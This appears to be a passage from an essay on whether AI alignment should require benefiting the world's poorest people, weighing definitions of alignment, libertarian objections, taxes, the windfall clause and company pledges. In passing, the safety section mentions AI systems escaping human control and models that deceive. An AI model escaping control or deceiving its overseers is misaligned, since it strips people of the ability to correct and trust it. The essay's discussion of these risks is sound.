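A call-centre agent in Manila is poor compared with a customer in California, but much better off than a subsistence farmer. If the agent loses the job to AI, poorer people could still be harmed if the agent stops sending money to relatives in a village. AI is less likely to take the jobs of the very poor directly. The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate about 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. Much of the work in poorer countries is manual, which also limits how much AI can raise these workers' productivity.

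### Cheaper AI, dearer phones

AI itself is getting cheaper quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model that could answer 75% of the questions on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the same performance cost 0.04 cents a question, so a charity could buy 2,500 answers for a dollar.

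For many poor people, then, the main costs of using AI are now the phone, the data plan and the electricity. Demand for AI is making phones more expensive, because data centres use large quantities of the memory chips that phones also need. In a forecast that Android Authority reported in December 2026, the market research firm IDC expected the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% this year. It expected manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones costing less than $200 in 2027, about two-thirds fewer than the 533 million shipped in 2025.

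For someone who lives on $3 a day, a $200 phone costs as much as everything they consume in more than two months, and probably longer, because the poverty line adjusts for lower prices in poor countries. Most people that poor were not going to buy one anyway. The shortage will probably do most harm to people slightly better off, who could just afford a cheap smartphone before and now cannot. They also lose mobile banking, contact with relatives and everything else a phone provides, whether or not they ever wanted AI. Second-hand phones may reduce the harm, but their prices tend to rise when new ones become scarce.

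Services that work over an ordinary voice call avoid part of this problem. The World Bank recommends them for people who cannot read or cannot afford a smartphone, and cheap models make them easier to provide. These services would still not reach the 43% of people aged ten and over in low-income countries who own no phone, unless someone shares one with them or a local health worker makes the call.

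### No harm, some benefit, greatest benefit

Much of this evidence is indirect, but it bears differently on the three readings of the requirement that AI benefit the worst-off.

On the no-harm reading, the answer is uncertain. Most AI products do not reach the very poor, so each probably passes on its own. The harms come mainly from the industry's combined demand for minerals, memory chips and electricity, which no single product causes. Some miners and some people priced out of a phone are probably worse off than they would be without AI. It is unknown whether the poorest tenth of humanity is worse off as a group, because better forecasts and medical screening could outweigh these losses or could still be too rare to do so.

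The some-benefit reading has better support, at least for particular systems. Rori and PROMPTS appear to have helped people who were poor by the standards of rich countries, and similar tools have very likely helped some who were extremely poor. But this does not show a significant benefit to the worst-off as a group. Suppose everyone in a very poor population has a well-being of 20, and AI raises it to 30 for the one in 450 people who use it. The average rises only to about 20.02. If ten times as many people use it, the average rises only to about 20.2. For the group to benefit significantly, the benefits that reach people indirectly, through clinics and governments, would have to be much larger than anyone has yet shown.

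AI's benefits to the world's poorest people may grow. In a very optimistic World Bank scenario for the 2020s, AI raises potential growth in developing countries from 4.1% to 4.9% a year. If this faster growth lasted long enough and poor people shared in it, it would help them more than all the AI applications tested so far. In the same scenario, growth in advanced economies rises from 1.2% to 3.6%, an increase three times as large.

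The greatest-benefit reading is the easiest to judge, because AI fails it if any feasible alternative would do more for the worst-off. The biggest American AI companies expect to spend more than $750 billion on infrastructure in 2026. One per cent of that would pay for 1.5 billion places on a programme that costs as little as Rori. The real cost would be much higher for children without phones, electricity or teachers, and the companies' shareholders might object. But it is very likely that some feasible use of $7.5 billion would help the poorest more than the present one does.

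A defender of the industry could reply that heavy investment in advanced models makes AI cheap, and that poor people will gain more from this in the long run than from any charity now. That could justify most of the spending. It is a weaker defence of the last one per cent of spending, because cutting that would hardly slow investment. The argument also depends on very poor people eventually being able to use what the investment produces.

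Better data could narrow the uncertainty about the other two readings. The surveys used to count the poor record what households consume, but usually not whether AI changed it. AI companies know what people ask their models, but seldom how those people live. Phone records are a poor substitute for surveys, since in Togo they did not show the benefits of cash payments that surveys had found. Researchers who run trials could report results separately for participants below the extreme poverty line, and follow a sample of people in the same villages who never use the system. National surveys could add questions about AI in clinics and schools as well as on phones, and about the price of the last phone a family bought or gave up trying to buy.

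## Should helping the worst-off be a condition of alignment?

Gabriel's condition combines a moral claim about who should benefit from AI with a claim about what alignment means, and some objections to it don't dispute the moral claim. For example, someone can think that AI companies owe the world's poorest people a great deal and still find it odd to call a translation program misaligned because it does nothing for them.

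### What the word covers

Many researchers use "alignment" in a narrower sense than Gabriel does. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Researchers usually call this intent alignment, and it doesn't depend on how much the AI knows or how well it succeeds. An assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its operator likes them is still aligned. An assistant that helps a landlord evict poor tenants is also aligned, if that is what the landlord wants. On this definition, working out what is right and improving the lives of people who never use the system are both separate problems from alignment.

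The AI policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe makes a similar distinction between aligned and beneficial AI, using Gabriel's list of six things an AI could be aligned with. An AI that follows one person's instructions, intentions or preferences may do no good, depending on what that person wants. An AI that serves one person's interests may still neglect everyone else's, whereas beneficial AI aims to help many people or all of them. According to O'Keefe, only alignment with values, the sixth on the list, would make an AI beneficial by definition. This seems too generous, since a society's values might give no weight to foreigners. O'Keefe adds that an AI can benefit people without being well aligned, although alignment might help.

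Other definitions are much broader. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) calls an AI misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the relevant humans, and treats combining many people's preferences as an alignment problem. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) keeps both ideas but gives them different names. A system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it pursues the goals of society, including everyone it affects. A system can be directly aligned but not socially aligned if it meets its operator's goal while making society more polarised.

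*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) identifies three ideals of alignment in the research literature. Some researchers want AI to carry out its tasks reliably, some want it not to create or worsen harmful social trends, and others want to prevent it from pursuing dangerous goals and escaping human control. Gabriel's condition is closest to the second ideal, but it requires AI to improve things, whereas the second ideal mostly requires AI not to make them worse.

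A definition of "alignment" cannot settle what developers owe to anyone. If the word means only intent alignment, we can still state Gabriel's condition as a duty of developers, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do with their claim about universal benefit. Christiano has no strong view about which problem should be called "alignment", as long as there is some term for the problem of getting an AI to try to do what its operator wants.

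The definition of "aligned" still matters. If a company says its model is aligned, the public may conclude that the model is good for society, when the company has tested only whether it follows instructions. But a broad definition also carries a risk, and Christiano prefers a narrow one partly because broader ones add problems that he considers much less urgent and that probably need quite different techniques. For example, an engineer who knows how to detect deception in a model may know nothing about delivering health care in Malawi.

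Gabriel and the philosopher Geoff Keeling give the best reply to the narrow definition in a 2025 paper with the same title as Gabriel's Oxford talk, *A Matter of Principle?* They argue that alignment with human intentions is incomplete, because it gives too little guidance to a system that deals with several parties in many settings. A hospital assistant, for instance, may serve a doctor, a patient and an insurer who want different things. They also think alignment with intentions has the wrong kind of justification, because it ignores the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects. They make the same two criticisms of the popular aim that AI should be helpful, honest and harmless.

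This is a good argument for wanting more than intent alignment. But it concerns the people a system affects, and many systems have no noticeable effect on the world's worst-off.

### A tool that does nothing for the poorest

Suppose a company makes a program that translates between Danish and Dutch. It is accurate and cheap, discloses its mistakes, and leaves no one worse off, but it does nothing for a landless labourer in Niger. If Gabriel's condition applied to each system separately, this program would count as misaligned, as would the chess program.

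If alignment is also a condition of release, the result is harmful as well as odd. Keeping the program off the market would make its users worse off without helping the labourer. That is a form of levelling down, which prioritarians and moderate egalitarians reject on balance. A defender of the condition could say that the company should have built something else, but this is a complaint about how the company used its money and staff, since the program has no defect that an engineer could fix.

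One reply is to apply the test to AI as a whole. In 2017, AI researchers and others drew up the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, one of which is that AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible. In an interview for *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018), the computer scientist Susan Craw agreed with this principle, but only for AI technologies "taken as a whole". On this reading, the Danish program is acceptable as long as other AI systems help the people it leaves out.

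The Asilomar principle, however, measures benefit by the number of people helped, so it is not quite a principle for the worst-off. An industry that helped the richest seven billion people and ignored the rest would score higher than one that helped only the poorest billion. John Havens, who ran an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, wanted to add that people should benefit regardless of their wealth. Patrick Lin, a philosopher, worried that the principle assumes consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally, which could permit serious harm to a few people for the sake of many.

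In *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*, Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020) argue that researchers concentrate too much on individual algorithms and should assess the alignment of whole systems, including the people and institutions around the software. This approach falls between judging each program separately and judging AI as a whole. For example, evaluators could assess a country's AI-supported health service, including its clinics, staff and prices, by whether its poorest patients gain, without considering the Danish program.

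Another reply is to treat alignment as a matter of degree. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that a system can be aligned only relative to particular people, whom he calls its principals, and never completely. The principals include "shareholders", meaning everyone who builds, sells, regulates or uses the system, and "stakeholders", meaning everyone it affects. The important question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs.

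LaCroix's example of predictive policing shows how a system can be aligned with one of the two groups but not the other. The police want to reduce crime, but the software learns from arrest records, which depend on where officers have patrolled. So it sends more officers to neighbourhoods that were already over-policed, where they make more arrests and confirm the prediction. The software could satisfy a police department that wants high arrest figures while being badly misaligned with the residents.

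On this approach, the policing software differs from the Danish program because it harms people who have no say in it, while the program only fails to help some people. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* similarly treats alignment as a balance among the preferences, goals and needs of several parties. A system can upset this balance by serving its users in ways that harm other people, but the Danish program does not harm the labourer by serving its users.

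If alignment comes in degrees, though, Gabriel's condition can no longer be something a system must meet before it counts as "value-aligned". A health assistant that raised the poorest people's well-being from 20 to 30 would be better aligned with respect to them than one that raised it to 22, but neither would become simply "value-aligned" at any point. This loss seems acceptable, because someone who wants a firm requirement can still set a minimum for developers or for health services, where it is clear who needs to act if the minimum isn't met.

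### Imposing a disputed principle

Gabriel argued that designers should not build one moral theory into a powerful technology, because this would impose the theory on people who reasonably reject it. Priority for the worst-off is also a disputed view, so the same argument could count against his own condition that aligned AI benefit the worst-off.

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick would reject this condition. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that if people acquire things fairly and exchange them voluntarily, the resulting distribution is just, however unequal it is. He saw rights as limits on what anyone may do to a person, even to produce better outcomes for others. On this view, a company that has violated nobody's rights may choose to help the poor but does not owe them a share of its profits. Other critics accept redistribution but think we owe more to our compatriots,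 and sufficientarians think priority for the worst-off ends when everyone has enough. The table gives a typical answer for each view, though each view's supporters differ.

| View | AI must not harm the worst-off | AI must benefit them | AI must benefit them as much as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian | Yes, if harm means violating rights | No, though companies may choose to help | No |
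| Special duties to compatriots | Yes | Perhaps, to meet basic needs abroad | Only within one country |
| Sufficientarian | Yes, if they lack enough | Yes, until they have enough | No |

Libertarians may have more objections to the AI industry than this suggests. Nozick thought that people who acquire something unjustly must put it right, and LaCroix notes that developers have trained models on copyrighted work and personal data, often without consent or payment. But if this is unjust, compensation should go to the people who produced the data. People who have never been online produced very little of it, so this argument does not support giving priority to the worst-off.

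Gabriel offers an alternative that more people might accept, based on what Rawls called an "overlapping consensus", an agreement on principles among people who support them for different reasons. Human rights are the leading candidate for such a consensus. Some people support them because they think human life is sacred, others because they see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state, and others because rights have a good record of reducing harm. Scholars have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions.

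A human-rights standard could achieve much of what Gabriel's condition would. International law recognises rights to food, shelter, health care and education, and the worst-off people very often lack these things. An AI programme that helped to fulfil these rights would therefore tend to reach many of them, without requiring anyone to accept the difference principle. The standard would require nothing further once everyone's rights were secure.

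Gabriel observes that negative rights, such as the right not to be attacked, have wide support but do not tell designers which goals to pursue. Positive rights to goods and services would do so, but they have significantly less support in practice. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat individuals, so someone has to work out what they require of a company or an AI system. The philosopher Henry Shue regards human rights as guarantees against standard threats to people's lives, and Gabriel suggests that digital technology might create new threats of this kind. One might be that people cannot claim food aid because an algorithm cannot find their phone records.

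Codes of AI ethics are another possible source of consensus. Gabriel discusses a survey of 84 of them, which found that they converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But people who agree that AI should be fair may disagree about whether fairness concerns only bias in procedures or also who gains and who loses. The largest share of the codes came from companies, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little representation. A consensus based on these codes would largely leave out the regions where many of the worst-off live. It might also be too vague to use. LaCroix argues that the more people's values we try to include, the less those values have in common, until only abstract words such as "justice" remain.

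Leaving distribution out of AI principles would not be neutral either. If developers ignore the question, market demand determines whose languages and illnesses get attention, and many egalitarians reject that result as firmly as Nozick rejects redistribution. *Justice After Identity* (2026) concludes that disagreement about values makes alignment inseparable from justice. It also warns that alignment can narrow the range of moral views. A model that told hundreds of millions of users that maximin is the correct theory of justice would clearly do this. A company that funds Chichewa speech recognition imposes much less, because nobody has to change their beliefs. Nozick's objection would apply only if someone forced the company to fund it.

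Gabriel and Keeling respond to disagreement by describing alignment as the fair treatment of claims, under whatever principles fair processes produce. This avoids choosing a principle in advance, but the result then depends on who takes part and how strong each person's claim is. If only people directly affected by a system have a claim on it, villagers without electricity may have no claim on any particular system, although they might have one on how a country or an industry uses its resources.

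*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that starts from Gabriel's 2020 paper, draws on John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Suppose two patients need the only place on a treatment programme, and the first has a claim three times as strong as the second's. A lottery that gives the first a 75% chance and the second a 25% chance would respect both claims. Giving the place to the first patient automatically would treat the second as having no claim. If being worse off strengthens a claim, this theory supports giving extra weight to the worst-off. It gives little support to the greatest-benefit reading, which ignores everyone else's claims whenever the worst-off could gain.

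### Why not leave it to taxes?

Even people who want much more redistribution may think AI is the wrong tool for it. The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 1994 that governments should redistribute through taxes and transfers, and choose other legal rules for their efficiency. They were writing about rules such as those on who must pay for accidents, but their argument extends naturally to rules about AI.

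Suppose a rule makes AI services more expensive as customers' incomes rise, and the extra money pays for cheaper access for the poor. If a customer who earns another $100 pays $1 more for AI, the rule reduces the reward for work by as much as a one-point rise in income tax would. But it also discourages richer customers from using AI, even when the service is worth more to them than it costs to provide. A government could avoid this second distortion by replacing the rule with the tax, and use the savings to make both rich and poor better off.

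Vox's *How "windfall profits" from AI companies could fund a universal basic income* also ranks taxes as the most important way to share AI profits in the long run, ahead of charity and company pledges. In a country with an effective tax system, this is a serious objection to asking every AI product to redistribute income.

The case for relying on later redistribution is much weaker when the goods at stake are not money. Gabriel argues that private innovation followed by redistribution is not enough, because people can prevent some inequalities only while designing a system. His main example is self-respect. A later payment does not undo the humiliation of being treated as a likely fraud. Similarly, if a diagnostic tool misses cancers in poor patients because its developers had no data from their clinics, money paid afterwards may come too late, and correcting the data beforehand may cost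 less.

Kaplow and Shavell's argument also assumes a government that can tax the people who gain and pay the people who do not. No such government exists for the whole world. If an American company makes large profits from AI, the United States can tax them, but American voters decide whether any of the money goes to Niger. The argument therefore supports taxing more and giving more abroad, but no existing system redistributes the gains worldwide. *Democratising AI* (2023) reports a further concern that taxation might not be able to deal with the windfall profits of a few dominant labs.

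*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes filling this gap by having AI companies sign a binding promise, before anyone knows which of them will succeed, to donate part of any extremely large profits. The amount would depend on a company's annual profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Profit would be divided into brackets, as with income tax, and each bracket's rate would apply only to the profit within it.

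| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It donates nothing from the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.41 trillion ($24 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). In total, it donates about $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit. The expected cost of signing is low because few companies have a significant chance of earning that much. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this also makes the promise lawful for American companies, since courts judge such commitments by their expected cost when the company made them.

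Proponents of the windfall clause accept that taxes might be better overall, but think it is easier to persuade a few companies than a political majority, and point out that donations can cross borders. However, the clause does not require giving priority to the worst-off. The money should benefit humanity broadly and, in particular, reduce the harm that AI causes, so the distributors could spend most of it on retraining office workers in rich countries. The clause would also raise little money until profits became enormous. With gross world product at roughly $120 trillion, a company would owe nothing on its first $120 billion of annual profit.

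### What companies and governments have promised

The leading developers have not adopted the windfall clause in this form, but two have made large promises. OpenAI used to cap its investors' returns. First-round investors could earn up to a hundred times what they put in, and profits beyond the cap were to go to the nonprofit that controls the company. In the restructuring of October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, instead received 26% of the shares. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) put the stake's value at about $130 billion. The old arrangement would have given the public a great deal, but only once profits were huge, whereas the new one gives the foundation its share of the company's value from the start.

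The foundation has given away very little of this so far. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025, or 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at the end of the year. In October 2025 it promised to spend $25 billion, and in March 2026 it promised $1 billion over the following year. The $25 billion promise has no deadline, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The money is for health research and for reducing the harm AI may do to jobs, the economy and mental health, especially children's.

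The OpenAI Foundation's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, but the 163 organisations that will share $50 million of its community grants are all based in the United States (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). The foundation's health research could do far more than these grants for the world's poorest people, depending on the diseases it covers and the price of any treatments. One of its priorities is Alzheimer's disease, which mostly affects older people, and the poorest are less likely to reach old age.

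Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline that Anthropic has not yet disclosed. Its co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares. About 20% of Anthropic's shares would go to public purposes, counting these pledges and a scheme that matches employees' donations.

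Anthropic's fund might pay for nonprofit work, efforts to deal with AI's effects on jobs, or direct payments to "specific populations". The world's poorest people could be one such population, but Anthropic has not said so. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* also reports that the fund still needs shareholders' approval and that the companies have not settled who will choose the beneficiaries.

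If the OpenAI Foundation divided its entire $1 billion for the year among the 811 million people in extreme poverty, each would receive about $1.20. Anthropic was worth close to $1 trillion earlier in 2026, so 5% of it would be about $50 billion, or $62 each. That would cover roughly a month of consumption for a person in extreme poverty, and perhaps more, because a dollar buys more in poor countries. It would be a real benefit, but the fund could provide it only once and would have to give them everything it had.

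Governments have promised less money and have mixed motives. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* contrasts a United Nations advisory body, which wants benefit sharing in order to help countries develop and govern themselves, with Trump administration officials, who want other countries to use American AI so that adversaries have less influence over those countries. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN member states asked the Secretary-General to develop voluntary ways of financing AI capacity-building, such as training for developing countries, but did not oblige any government or company to pay.

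A government that wants allies will tend to offer AI where it gains the most influence, which may not be where people are poorest. Such an offer could still help many poor people, but the existing promises fall far short of a world tax system, and none of them requires that the worst-off benefit. If redistribution is left to taxes, as the objection proposes, the world's poorest people will therefore have to wait for institutions that do not yet exist.

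### Safety first

Some people would accept the case for sharing AI's benefits but say that sharing should wait, because preventing catastrophe matters more. If an AI system escapes human control or helps someone start a pandemic, there may be no benefits left to share. Many people who build AI take such risks seriously. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that in July 2026 workers at the four companies asked Washington to help build a plan to slow AI down.

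Strong priority for the worst-off is compatible with great caution about AI. Gabriel's own list of what people behind the veil of ignorance would want begins with safety. Suppose that if a powerful system were delayed for a year, 100,000 very poor people whom it would have saved would die, but the risk of human extinction would fall by 0.1 percentage points. With about 8.3 billion people alive, the delay would save 8.3 million lives in expectation. Even if each of the 100,000 lives counted ten times as much as an average life, the delay would be worth it. These figures are invented, and nobody can measure such a small change in the risk of extinction, so similar sums could justify almost any delay. The example shows only that someone who gives strong priority to the poor can also favor great caution.

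Smaller disasters also harm poor people more. If an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down a mobile-money network for a month, a rich customer could use savings or a credit card, while a family that receives its aid by phone might go hungry. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that all of humanity bears the risks of developing AI, even if only a few companies receive the profits. The people who get the least from AI therefore have a strong interest in its safety, and a claim to compensation for risks they never agreed to take. Even someone who rejects general redistribution has this reason to think that developers owe these people something.

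Delay also harms some people more than others. Waiting another year for a good AI medical assistant matters little to someone who can see a doctor tomorrow, but may be fatal to a child who lives a day's walk from a clinic. The harm from a slowdown therefore depends on what it delays. A mathematics tutor that works by text message, for example, can run on models that companies already sell. Developers could pause work on their most capable systems and go on adapting existing ones for clinics, farms and schools in poor countries.

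The two aims sometimes conflict. Jha and colleagues give the example of hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as facts. Reducing them would protect users from misinformation, and poor patients with no doctor to check an answer would have much to gain. But it would also make models more competent, which researchers worried about AI escaping human control may oppose without extra safeguards. LaCroix expects alignment to become harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and serve more varied people. Reaching the world's poorest would involve these changes, so safety tests would have to cover the new languages and places as well.

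In other respects, sharing benefits might make AI safer. Companies in a race may release systems too early because the winner stands to gain so much. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models such a race and finds that companies would benefit from joining a windfall clause under a wide range of conditions. The simulated companies joined more often when the competition was more dangerous, and rarely wanted to leave after learning how capable their rivals were. Real companies have had seven years to adopt the clause and have not done so. But the result counts against the assumption that every dollar promised to the public makes AI less safe.

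A company may also cite the needs of the poor as an argument against slowing down. That argument works only if its products would reach poor people soon, and most people in low-income countries are still offline. A company that cites children without access to a clinic as a reason to hurry should be able to specify the clinics, languages and phones through which its next model will help them.
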